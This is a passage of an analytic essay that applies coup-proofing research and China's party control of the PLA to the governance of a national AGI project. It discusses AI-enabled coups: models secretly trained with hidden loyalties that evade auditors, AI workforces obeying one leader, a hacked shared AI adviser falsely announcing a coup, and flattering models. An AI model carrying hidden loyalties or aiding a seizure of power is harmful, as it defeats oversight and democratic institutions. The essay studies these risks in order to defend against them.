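De Bruin later assembled much better data. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) describes her dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010, which records how each force was commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed. In her book, she agrees with Powell that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed, but finds that it does not deter attempts and that creating a new force raises the risk of an attempt in the following year.

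The kind of force seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. Among De Bruin's cases, Cuba and Sierra Leone created police forces and avoided a successful coup, while Mali's militia and Ghana's presidential guard did not save their presidents from one. The Strategy Bridge notes her own caveat that causation could run the other way, because a leader who expects a coup has more reason to create a new force.

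The chance of a coup attempt and the chance that it succeeds need separate figures, as an invented example shows. Suppose a ruler faces a 5 percent chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of losing power is 2.5 percent. A new guard cuts the success rate from 50 to 25 percent. If the army's resentment of the guard raises the chance of an attempt to 8 percent, the risk of losing power falls to 2 percent. If it raises the chance to 12 percent, the risk rises to 3 percent, and the guard has made the ruler less safe.

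Other researchers are more skeptical. *Rethinking Coup Risk* calls the evidence on counterbalancing "quite mixed". *The Myth of Coup-proofing* studied the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and found that coup-proofing gives rulers more time in power, but their risk of being overthrown in a coup stays high however long they rule. The economist Jerg Gutmann, who had earlier tested 66 proposed causes of coups with two colleagues, reviewed De Bruin's book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. He was also unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

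The finding that rival forces make coups less likely to succeed fits both De Bruin's case studies and Singh's theory, so it deserves more confidence than any claim about whether they deter attempts. For an AGI project, this suggests that a second laboratory would help defeat a plot but might not discourage one.

### Weaker armies and civil wars

Counterbalancing makes an army worse at fighting foreign enemies. Saudi Arabia restricted fuel for air force training flights, which kept pilots from flying far but limited their practice. Iraq's Popular Army, a party militia, grew to perhaps 650,000 people during the war with Iran and often collapsed when the Iranians attacked. In October 1980, Iraq needed its Republican Guard brigade to capture Khorramshahr, but sent one of the brigade's units back to Baghdad to protect the regime. *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Powell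 2014) describes counterbalancing as a drain on resources and combat effectiveness.

A weak army can also encourage rebellion. Powell (2017) argues in *Leader Survival Strategies* that the danger is greatest when rulers are so afraid of a coup that they won't send their best troops away from the capital.

A coup that meets armed resistance can also turn into a civil war. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that led to civil war. De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, argues that counterweights can give soldiers and police reasons to keep fighting. The guard commander in the example has little to lose by fighting on, because surrender would also mean the end of the guard.

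### How AI could remove the need for followers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to cooperate. AI could remove that dependence in three ways:

- **Loyal workforces.** A leader replaces people with AI systems that obey only the leader. A president could insist on this for military robots by pointing out that the president is commander in chief.
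- **Hidden loyalties.** A developer trains a model that appears to serve the government but secretly serves someone else. The developer's AI staff could then build the same loyalty into each new model until one reaches the armed forces.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack military systems or design weapons.

AI that answers to one person, hidden loyalties and a large lead over outsiders can reinforce each other. In one of the report's scenarios, the head of a national AI project replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him and has it build a hidden loyalty to him into every later model. The project is so far ahead that no outside body can detect the hidden loyalty. The army then buys its robots from the project, and he uses them to surround the White House.

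A general in charge of a military-run project would need fewer steps to stage a coup than this civilian director, because the general might already command some of the robots. A president who controlled both the project and the armed forces would need even fewer.

The first two mechanisms require AI to be widely used in the government or the armed forces, and all three require AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025. The argument about hidden loyalties also depends on auditors falling behind developers. Forethought accepts that detection methods will improve too, but worries that auditors will have weaker AI than the developer, or too little access to the model and its training data. Controlling the capital would not be enough to run a country. Until robots can operate power stations and hospitals, a new ruler would still need human workers, who could go on strike.

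### What an AGI project could divide

An army is easy to count in brigades. In an AGI project, the government could divide power over at least five things.

| Part of the project | What it could do about a plot | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second developer | Examine the first developer's model and help the government resist it | Little use if its own model is far behind |
| Sites with the computers | Cut off power to the model | Plotters may already have a copy elsewhere |
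| Holders of the keys to the weights | Refuse to approve a copy or a change to the model | Cannot stop a copy that has already escaped |
| Auditors | Find a hidden loyalty and raise the alarm | Cannot stop anything themselves |
| Suppliers of military AI | Keep part of the armed forces out of the plot | May all depend on the same underlying model |

Auditors and keyholders are ordinary checks, because they depend on others to act on what they report or refuse. Only the second developer, the computing sites and the suppliers could do much to resist on their own.

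By Quinlivan's standards, the computing sites would make a good counterweight. A site operator with a separate chain of command would control computers the plotters needed, much as the Saudi National Guard is positioned on the road to the capital. The operator could cut the model's electricity without understanding the model, but should still need a second person's agreement for a long shutdown, as a keyholder would.

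The second developer would need a model nearly as good as the first developer's, just as a parallel army needs tanks if the regular army has them. Its staff would also need a reason to resist a coup, and they would have one if they expected the plotters to close their laboratory or take its computers. De Bruin thinks presidential guards and militias come to oppose coups for the same kind of reason.

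Timing might matter too. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) draws on research suggesting that coup-proofing depends heavily on when a ruler does it. If a government let one laboratory become dominant and then announced a rival, the first laboratory's leaders would have a reason to act before the rival was ready. Starting with two laboratories, or keeping existing companies separate, would be safer.

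### One project or two

Suppose each project has a 2 percent chance in a given year that its leaders will try to seize power with its model. If there is only one project and nobody can resist it, the annual risk of a successful coup is 2 percent.

With two independent projects, the chance that exactly one attempts a coup is 3.92 percent, since there are two groups of potential plotters. If the other project stops three attempts in four, the total risk falls to about 1 percent. If it stops only one in four, the total risk rises to about 3 percent. Both totals include the 0.04 percent chance that both projects try. The second project therefore reduces the risk only if it would stop the first more than half the time. A rival a year behind might not manage that, in which case it would add to the risk by giving another set of leaders a chance to try.

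The risk of theft is a stronger argument for one project. If a spy has a 10 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one laboratory, two independent laboratories have a 19 percent chance each year of losing at least one set. A single project could also spend the whole security budget on one site. Two projects could reduce this disadvantage by sharing guards and security standards, but an insider in the shared security service might then get into both.

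The effect on racing is harder to judge. Two laboratories that compete to finish first may cut back on testing, and Forethought lists less racing and more money for safety among the benefits of centralization. But a single American project would still be racing China. The government could also pay two laboratories partly for finding faults in each other's models, so that speed is not all it rewards.

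The laboratories would have to talk to each other for this to work, and their leaders might use that contact to plot together. De Bruin's results are fairly reassuring, because they suggest that keeping forces from coordinating contributes little to preventing coups. The laboratories could share test results and still have good reasons to resist each other's plots.

Forethought concludes that governments should avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks. That seems right where a close second developer already exists. If the only possible rival were far behind, it would be better to divide control within one project by giving the computers, the weights and the audits to separate organizations. Forethought also suggests letting several organizations sell access to a model trained by one project. This would spread the model's abilities more widely, but any flaw in the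 model would affect all of those organizations.

Rival laboratories could also end up fighting each other, as rival forces did in the Dominican civil war. If each laboratory had AI that could break into the other's computers, a false report of a coup might start a fight that damaged hospitals and power grids. The laboratories should therefore be able to inspect each other's models and protect government networks, but someone else should hold any power to attack.

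### When AI soldiers don't change sides

The officers in Singh's account hesitate to join a coup because they might end up on the losing side. The threat of prison does not deter a robot trained to obey one general, so the general does not need to persuade it that the coup will succeed. The robot's loyalty can also influence undecided people. If the colonel in the earlier example gave a coup a 45 percent chance of success, and learning that the robots would certainly take part raised this to 60 percent, joining would become the better choice.

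As long as people make up most of the armed forces, their doubts can defeat a coup. Forethought notes that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other units from intervening. A general with a few hundred robots would likewise need the human units to stay in their barracks, and a counterweight such as a loyal guard could still persuade them to resist. In a fully automated force, there would be no human units to persuade, so the counterweight would have to defeat the plotters' forces in combat.

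The best remedies would leave some choices to humans. Forethought proposes that lower-ranking officers each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would need the cooperation of many officers to use many weapons. More speculatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on citizens at home, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any human insurrection. Plotters would then have to win over those soldiers, as they do now. But the rule would be hard to write, because a model might not be able to tell a citizen from a foreign soldier in civilian clothes.

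Weapons could also have a remote off switch in simple, fixed code that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. An enemy would try to use it too, so the switch brings back the always/never dilemma in a new form.

### When both sides run the same model

Two security forces that run the same AI might share a loyalty, unlike two armies that only use the same rifle, because a hidden loyalty in the model would be in every copy. In the example with two projects, if both ran such a model, the second project would stop almost no plots, however many people it employed.

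Rival forces can be vulnerable to the same sabotage even if they buy weapons from different manufacturers. Suppose the army buys drones from one company and the presidential guard from another, but both companies use the same laboratory's AI to write the software. Forethought warns that the laboratory could subvert both sets of drones, so it wants several independent AI projects behind the weapons, as well as several manufacturers. Two separately trained models could also share a weakness if one learned from the other's answers or both used the same outside software, so buyers would need to ask how each supplier built its system.

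A shared AI adviser could be as dangerous as shared weapons. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI for strategic advice because it is the best available. A few conspirators hack it, and it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Singh calls this tactic "making a fact", and the AI would be a much more effective way to do it than a radio broadcast. Officers could protect themselves by confirming any such report with a person they know, over a channel that the AI does not control.

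Two laboratories that both answered to the president might stop a rebellious general, but even with separate models they would do little against a president who wanted to stay in office illegally. Keyholders who all obey one director have the same weakness. At least one counterweight should therefore answer to someone else. A privately owned developer would be harder for a president to take over, though its chief executive might also want to seize power. Congress cannot command troops, but its own AI specialists could use a separate developer's model to test every system the armed forces plan to use inside the country.

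## Party control of the military and of AI in China

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without losing power to a general. It has relied more on placing its own organization inside the People's Liberation Army (PLA) than on rival armies. This is subjective control on a large scale, and a ruling party could try the same methods on an AGI laboratory. The results in the PLA are mixed. The army has shown no sign of rebelling, but since 2023 China's leader, Xi Jinping, appears to have removed most of the generals he had recently promoted.

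### An army of the party

Unlike the American military, which serves the state whoever wins the election, the PLA serves the party, under the principle that "the party commands the gun". Deng (2026), in *The Quiet Purge*, credits this principle with preventing a backlash against the purges, because it keeps officers from building their own authority.

The party's Central Military Commission commands the PLA. A state commission also exists on paper, with the same members. Since 2017 the commission has normally had a chairman, two vice chairmen and four other members. Xi is the chairman and the only civilian, and under the "chairman responsibility system" he claims the right to make every military decision. One person can't make them all, so the party has several ways to watch its officers:

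- Political commissars serve beside commanders, usually at the same rank, and check that units follow the party's orders.
- Party committees, which include both the commander and the commissar, make a unit's major decisions.
- The Political Work Department keeps files on officers' political records and recommends people for senior posts.
- Discipline inspectors investigate corruption and disloyalty.

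Nearly all of these monitors are soldiers themselves. Wuthnow and Saunders (2024), who study the PLA at the US National Defense University, therefore describe it in *More Red but Still Expert* as a "self-policing organization with almost no genuine civilian party oversight".

Many analysts call the resulting bargain "conditional compliance". In *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, Saunders explains that since Deng Xiaoping's time the party has given the army considerable autonomy in military affairs in exchange for its political loyalty. This is close to what Huntington recommended, except that the loyalty is to one party. In *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?*, Lim (2024) applies agency theory to the arrangement and finds lasting faults of excessive delegation and insufficient oversight.

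Xi tried to improve oversight of the military in 2015 and 2016 by replacing a single political department with several separate watchdogs. He has since purged leaders of the Political Work Department, the military courts and the commission that supervises military law. Saunders suspects that the monitors had become corrupt too.

### The purges of 2023 to 2026

Xi's first purge, from 2012 to 2015, mostly removed officers at about the level of an American two-star general. The second began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles, and reached much higher. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, count 36 generals and lieutenant generals the party has officially purged since 2022. They list another 65 as missing or possibly purged, a less certain count because it depends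 on who failed to appear at important meetings. Together, those 101 officers had held about 52 percent of the PLA's senior posts.

In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior officer and a longtime associate of Xi, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. That left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector, on the commission. In September the Politburo, the party's top governing body, approved expelling Zhang Youxia and Liu from the party. In October the party gave Zhang Shengmin a seat on the Politburo, but he was still the only general on the commission, according to Wu (2026), in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*.

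The official explanation is corruption and disloyalty. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports the party's findings that the two men formed cliques and took huge bribes to help people win promotion. The party also says that the army has become "purer" and more effective. Foreign scholars also believe that corruption in the PLA is widespread, but the party has published no evidence against the two men that outsiders could check.

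In *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, Wuthnow tested four explanations against the careers of 43 officers the Pentagon listed as purged between 2023 and 2025.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xi was cleaning up one corrupt sector | Before June 2024, 13 of 15 officers had links to the Rocket Force or weapons buying | After that, 21 of 25 came from elsewhere |
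| Factions were fighting each other | 18 of the 43 had a career link to He Weidong, a purged vice chairman | Only four had served in the unit where his faction supposedly began |
| Xi was protecting his own power | He removed Zhang Youxia, who had the standing to threaten him | Few of the others had long career ties to Zhang |
| Xi wanted the army ready for war by 2027 | Most of the 43 had operational backgrounds, and inspectors had instructions to focus on readiness | The purges left important posts empty |

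Wuthnow prefers the last explanation, though he finds the third one most relevant to Zhang Youxia. His conclusion is reasonable but hard to disprove, because almost every senior commander has some responsibility for readiness. Career records also can't show what Xi was thinking.

Analysts disagree about whether the purges show that Xi is strong. The Lowy Institute's *Purging the generals confirms Xi's absolute power* argues that they do. Wuthnow agrees that Xi can remove anyone but points out that he would not have needed to if his generals had heeded his earlier warnings about corruption.

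Agency theory can accommodate both views, because punishing disobedience is different from detecting it. Of the 35 full generals and admirals Xi had promoted since 2020, Lin and colleagues think 32 came under investigation, and 29 of those were then purged or possibly purged. An officer whom Xi suspects therefore has perhaps a 90 percent chance of punishment. But even that high a chance deters little if Xi seldom detects disobedience, as in the earlier example of the secret training run.

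### Does fear prevent honest advice?

Frightened officers may obey orders but stop reporting bad news. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, notes that the commission's disciplinary rules of late 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". He also searched about 57,000 articles on AI, command and party control in the *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper. The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. None of the articles connected the purges with false reports that could end up in the data for military AI. Lim accepts that the absence may only mean nobody could publish the idea.

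Some American researchers think China's leaders want AI to compensate for officers they don't trust. But a system that relies on inflated readiness reports would repeat their errors and make them look precise. One that tracks submarines from sensor data would be much less affected. A *PLA Daily* article discussed in the South China Morning Post also warns that AI models that flatter their users could reinforce a commander's prejudices. Officially, the human commander still decides. Lim found 45 articles that asserted this in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

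There is less evidence that the purges have harmed operations. In 2024 the PLA launched two large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of the events that prompted them. Lin and colleagues report that comparable exercises in 2025 took 19 and 12 days to begin, and that exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six. But China's overall military activity in the region increased that year, and empty posts could explain the delays even if no officers were dishonest.

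Fear probably makes officers less likely to give honest advice, but they also hid problems when they had more autonomy and the army policed itself. Xi may have been reacting partly to that. Huntington's prediction that politically controlled armies lose battles remains untested in China because the country has not fought a major war since 1979. Wuthnow (2026), in *The Danger in the Middle*, expects the next commanders to be better qualified but less able to resist Xi if he becomes too optimistic about a war.

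### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian technology and industry to military needs. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 the party created a central commission to direct it, with Xi in charge. Procurement records give more detail about which Chinese technology companies work for the PLA, but some American officials treat the policy itself as proof that all of them do.

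*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted AI in every domain, including tools to help commanders make decisions and to combine data from different sensors. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined who won AI-related contracts in those years. State-owned defense companies and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but many smaller and newer companies that declared no state ownership also won contracts. In March 2026, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the PLA's adoption of AI is further along than most observers assume.

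The companies that build China's most advanced models are much less visible in this trade. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* finds no evidence that these companies have been deeply involved in the military-industrial complex, whereas American agencies use models from leading American companies. Reuters did find PLA tenders in 2025 that named models from DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the PLA can run its models without the company's help.

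Public records can't settle the matter because secret contracts would not appear in them. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* cautions that outsiders can't accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI, though it agrees that the PLA benefits from a strong civilian industry.

### What Beijing controls, and what it might be hiding

The Chinese government has considerable power over AI companies without owning them.

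| Type of control | Evidence | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Party cells | Company law requires firms to support party organizations on their premises | Whether a cell influences research |
| Travel limits | The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States | How many people this affected, and whether they could refuse |
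| Investment screening | In January 2026 the commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders | Whether officials wanted the technology for the state or only wanted to keep it from an American company |
| Legal duties | The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist intelligence work | How often agencies have used it on AI developers |

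The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering". Beijing can also influence companies through government purchases, model registration and access to computing power. With these tools, Beijing has less need to seize a laboratory, and seizing one could drive away the researchers who make it valuable.

No public evidence establishes the much stronger claim that Beijing is secretly running its own Manhattan Project for AGI. Chinese military writers are interested in AGI. In January 2025, for example, the *PLA Daily* published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* on its military theory page, but an essay like this isn't evidence that an AGI project has a budget or a laboratory.

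Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that Western writers have largely created the story of a US-China race to AGI. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* summarizes his argument that the story could become self-fulfilling and his observation that Chinese public statements put more emphasis on economic modernization. Public statements are weak evidence about a secret program, since a government that had one would be unlikely to announce it. But a large project would need many advanced chips and well-known researchers, so foreign intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing it. The lack of visible signs is therefore stronger evidence against a large project than against a small one.

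According to the Cairo Review, Beijing might tighten its control of AI if an American laboratory crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private companies with other priorities. An American military project intended to beat a Chinese one could therefore help bring the Chinese project about.

### Would party control suit an AGI project?

Saunders describes four ways Xi could try to control the PLA, and doubts that any will solve the problem. Each has an equivalent for controlling an AGI project.

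| Option for the PLA | Equivalent for an AGI project | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promote younger generals with few allies | Promote junior researchers | They have less experience and less standing to object |
| Strengthen the commissars and inspectors | Put loyalty officers in each team | They may become corrupt or fail to understand the work |
| Keep transferring and purging commanders | Replace team leaders often | Nobody stays long enough to do the job well |
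| Have outside agencies monitor the army | Have outside auditors test the model | The project may withhold information from them |

Purges would do more damage in a laboratory than they have in the PLA. The PLA has been able to fill vacancies with acting officers, who held 23 of the 52 key posts that Lin and colleagues examined. A project with 400 specialists would have far fewer people ready to step in. Commissars might also find it harder to notice a researcher training a hidden loyalty into the model than a colonel building a private following.

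Party control could still make open disobedience less likely than in an army, once AI did most of the work and the party could train loyalty into the model. Tests might miss a model's hidden loyalty to someone else, but a ruler who mainly feared rebellion would probably accept that risk.

Honest advice would suffer more. Among a hundred frightened generals, one or two may still tell the leader that a plan will fail. If the party trains a model to agree with its leader, every copy will tend to endorse the same bad plans. Engineers could test for this by giving the model the same war plan twice, once as the leader's idea and once as a junior officer's, and comparing its answers. They would then have to report the result to the leader, which might be as dangerous for them as criticizing the plan.

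The fourth option therefore seems best for an AGI project, as long as the auditors don't depend on the leader whose plans the model evaluates. Saunders thinks Xi is very unlikely to let independent journalists or legislators monitor the PLA. An American project could have such monitoring from the start if Congress insisted on access.

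## Which assumptions about armies fail for an AGI project

Huntington, Janowitz and Feaver wrote about large armed forces whose members wear uniforms and prepare to fight foreigners. A skeptic could object that their theories don't apply to a few hundred engineers with a powerful AI model. The objection depends on six assumptions that scholars have usually made about armies:

- The military holds the country's main means of coercion.
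- Using force takes many people, who have to cooperate.
- Anyone can tell soldiers from civilians.
- The force faces outward, toward foreign enemies.
- Civilians can correct their mistakes later.
- The danger comes from the agent (the armed forces) and not from the civilian principal.

### Who holds the means of coercion?

Rosa Brooks, a law professor who has held senior posts in the Defense and State Departments, disputes the assumption about coercion. She argues that the military is no longer the only coercive threat to democracy, or even the main one. The framers of the US Constitution had lived under British troops, at a time when armies and militias held nearly all the means of coercing people on a large scale, so they divided authority over the military between the president and Congress. Brooks thinks this focus made sense for most of American history.

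Some of her examples concern destruction. On September 11, 2001, 19 hijackers armed with boxcutters killed nearly 3,000 people. A small group or even one person might soon be able to engineer a deadly virus. The Stuxnet computer virus damaged Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the WannaCry attack shut down hospital systems in Britain in 2017. In 2021 one ransomware attack closed plants that supplied 20 percent of American meat, and another, on the Colonial Pipeline, caused fuel shortages in much of the eastern United States.

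Other examples involve no physical damage. People have used AI-generated pictures, video and audio to try to sway voters in France, Germany and the United States, though Brooks concedes that the effect on election results is hard to measure. She also says that Elon Musk kept Ukrainian forces from using his Starlink satellite internet service in a planned attack by declining to provide it in Crimea, an episode she dates to 2023. The US military also depends on Starlink.

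Brooks's most striking example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in January 2025 under Musk. A tiny team of computer experts took control of payroll, personnel and data systems at almost every federal agency. Within weeks it had put thousands of employees on leave, frozen or canceled billions of dollars in spending and locked senior officials out of their buildings and computers. Agencies that had resisted Trump in his first term quickly complied. Brooks writes that this ended effective opposition inside the government "without a shot fired".

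Some of these cases support Brooks's conclusion better than others. The hijackers and the ransomware gangs did great harm but could not make a government obey them for long. DOGE could, but only because the president gave it access and authority. Starlink is better evidence of a new independent power, since a private owner denied an army something it needed. Soldiers still matter more than she suggests, as events in South Korea in December 2024 showed.

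If she is right, though, civil-military theory may suit an AGI project better than it suits today's army. If the means of coercion are moving to the people who control essential computer systems, the theory would be an obvious fit for a project with the most capable model.

### A few hundred people

The US military has about 1.3 million people on active duty and nearly 800,000 in the Reserve and National Guard, according to Brooks, and the Defense Department employs another 680,000 civilians. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the core AGI team to be "a few hundred researchers". If the team had 400, the defense establishment would have about 7,000 people for each researcher.

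The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* That figure includes construction workers, and an AGI project would also need builders, guards and electricians. But most of these workers could not tell what the model was doing, so they would have no reason to refuse to take part.

A small staff makes an abuse of power easier. Suppose an illegal operation needs 50 people, each with an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 cooperate is about 8 percent. If the operation needs only five people, the chance is about 77 percent. The real difference would be smaller because an army can replace some of those who refuse. But AI that did the followers' work would widen it again.

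A small staff is also much easier to watch. Inspectors who interviewed eight researchers a week could get through all 400 in a year. At that rate, interviewing everyone in uniform would take more than 5,000 years. The project's small size is a problem for any theory that counts on soldiers refusing orders, but it helps with the monitoring that Feaver recommends.

### Uniforms and borders

The division between military and civilian work was already unclear before anyone proposed an AGI project. Brooks points out that the CIA, a civilian agency, carries out raids and drone strikes. Private contractors guard convoys, staff military detention facilities and maintain weapons. Officials have often decided case by case whether soldiers or civilians will run an operation, and have used gaps in the reporting rules to avoid telling Congress about it.

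Brooks sees a dilemma in defining "the military". If the term covers only the uniformed services, scholars will overlook other people who use force, but if it covers everyone who can use force on a large scale, the words "military" and "civilian" are no longer useful. Agency theory mostly avoids this problem because it needs only a principal and an agent. The problem is worse for Huntington's theory, which depends on a separate military profession.

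Armies have always been used at home as well as abroad. The framers worried about domestic revolts such as the Whiskey Rebellion, and in June 2025 the Trump administration sent Marines and National Guard troops to Los Angeles to support its immigration policy. People can see troops in a city, but if an AGI project used its model to look for flaws in a state election office's software instead of a foreign ministry's, people outside the project might not notice. The project would need a permanent record of every network the model examined, and inspectors from outside the chain of command would have to read it.

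A foreign operation can also have a domestic purpose. Prosecutors accused former South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol of sending drones to Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create an excuse for martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years in prison in that case on December 4, 2026. A rule that the model may attack only foreign targets would not have stopped a plan like that.

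### Can civilians correct their mistakes?

Feaver's defense of civilians' right to be wrong depends on voters being able to remove whoever made a mistake. With an AGI project, the harm from a mistake could spread in hours, before anyone could vote.

Ordinary legal remedies may be too slow. In *The Good Officer*, Dehn (2022) observes that whistleblower laws start an investigation but do not immediately stop an abuse of presidential power. He thinks that in some cases only resistance inside the executive branch can prevent lasting constitutional harm. If an inquiry takes eight weeks and the model finishes its work in two days, the inquiry can only establish what went wrong.

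The assumption that mistakes can be undone still holds for some of the project's work. If a model gave poor advice on logistics, staff could withdraw it with little harm beyond embarrassment. Waiting periods and joint approvals are worth the delay only for steps that can't be undone.

### When the danger comes from the elected leader

Most civil-military theory concerns soldiers who disobey. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) examines the "inverse" problem, in which commanders fear becoming accomplices in a civilian leader's attack on the constitution. Maurer wants Congress to pass a narrow "safe harbor" law that would check the president and guide officers who are ordered to take part in such an attack.

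Political scientists call the extreme case a self-coup, in which a sitting leader illegally weakens or shuts down another branch of government to keep or expand power. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, identified 31 self-coups and found that only two of the seven attempted in presidential democracies succeeded. John Chin and Joe Wright (Asia Times, December 2024) counted 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, and more than four in five succeeded. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 by leaders of all kinds between 1950 and 2022.

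Researchers define self-coups differently, so no single success rate deserves much weight. They agree more on why attempts fail. Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that a leader needs the military's support, and Chin and Wright find that most failures happen when military and party leaders abandon the leader.

South Korea is a recent example. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. According to the Constitutional Court's ruling (translated in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025), he told commanders to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Some members climbed over walls to get in. All 190 who reached the chamber voted to end martial law, which was lifted about six hours after it began.

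The court credited the voting procedure, but held that the Assembly could act so quickly only because the public resisted and because of the "passive execution of duties by the military and police". I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* recounts that another South Korean president ignored a similar vote in 1952. Feaver would normally call slow compliance with a superior's order shirking, but in Seoul it helped save the legislature.

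Those who obeyed more actively got into trouble. The Constitutional Court removed the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, for sending officers to block the lawmakers (Newsday, 2025). Yoon received a life sentence for rebellion, which he has appealed. The Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence (Kim, 2026). An American president might have less to fear from the courts. Maurer notes that presidents now have criminal immunity for most official acts.

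Parsons (2025) argues in *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too* that the soldiers had a duty to disobey, even though an ordinary soldier could not have known that night whether the declaration was legal. An army that attacks the president's opponents is no longer politically neutral, even if it is obeying orders. Parsons would allow soldiers only to refuse and accept their punishment, because active interference could turn into a coup.

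Smith (2025), in *The Dangerous Appeal of Military Insubordination*, had already argued that officers who judge the constitution for themselves are a greater danger. The Egyptian army removed an elected president in 2013 in the name of protecting society, and a repressive regime followed. Smith accepts that an order to launch a coup or shoot peaceful protesters would be illegal, but wants courts and Congress to deal with less obvious abuses. According to *Guardians or Guardrails?* in War on the Rocks, Rosa Brooks once took a similar view and argued against letting the military choose which presidential orders to obey.

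Parsons has the better argument about Seoul, because waiting for a court there would have been useless. Smith is right that the standard is vague, as Parsons partly admits. Neither discusses what should happen when the order goes to a machine that does not question it.

### A perfectly obedient project

Imagine that the project's 400 staff and its model do exactly what the president orders. Nobody leaks, exaggerates or delays, and inspectors never find any shirking. The president loses an election in November but means to stay in office after the term ends on January 20. Over the next eleven weeks, the president gives the project five orders:

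1. Search for irregularities in the five closest states.
2. Draft a lawsuit or public statement about each irregularity, however small.
3. Work out which judges, legislators and election officials could block a challenge to the result, and what pressure each would give in to.
4. Suspend uncooperative federal officials' access to pay and computer systems, on security grounds.
5. After noon on January 20, go on treating the former president's orders as valid.

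The president could plausibly defend the first two orders as lawful. Lawyers would object to the third and fourth, but the president could call them counterintelligence and security measures, and a court might take weeks to rule against them. Only the fifth is obviously illegal. By the time it is given, the officials who might have stopped the plan could already have lost their jobs or given in.

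Until January 20, this project meets all three of Lindsay Cohn's conditions for civilian control. The civilians have the authority to give orders, nobody unduly influences them, and the project obeys. Feaver's inspectors would also find no fault with it.

Training the project to disobey would not solve the problem. A less obedient staff might have leaked the third order or taken until February to carry it out, but it could also obstruct a fairly elected president it disliked.

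The missing element is constitutional control, which means that everyone in the chain of command, including the leader, stays within the constitution. Other branches of government can stop an order, and the leader's authority ends with the term. Control by an elected leader usually coincides with constitutional control because most of the leader's orders are lawful, but the two differ when the leader breaks the rules.

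American law builds the military chain of command around civilian control. The chain runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the combatant commander, according to NDU Press (2017). Congress and the courts are outside it. *They Make You Take an Oath to the Constitution* (2022) points out that laws and court rulings have little direct effect on the troops until the Pentagon turns them into orders. It concludes that if Congress fears an erratic president, it should write safeguards into law in advance instead of relying on generals.

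Officers themselves provide some constitutional control. They swear to support the Constitution, and their oath, unlike the enlisted oath, does not mention obeying orders, a difference the National Defense University teaches to senior officers.

The project could also issue the president credentials that expire at noon on January 20, and issue new ones only to the person whose election Congress has certified. If Congress had not certified anyone, the model would do only defensive work. This safeguard would take effect without anyone in the Pentagon passing on an order.

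But it would protect only against the fifth order, and a president could tell the engineers to remove it in December. Changing it should therefore require the consent of a keyholder outside the executive branch, if the courts allowed that. For the third and fourth orders, Congress would need to forbid the project from investigating or penalizing American officials without a judge's approval.

### Why the theories still apply

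Delegation is difficult with any number of agents. A secretary who can't tell if a safeguard will take three months or nine has the same problem whether three engineers or 3,000 made the estimate. Two officers in a missile silo could do more damage than an army division. Feaver studied control of nuclear weapons before he published his general theory of obedience.

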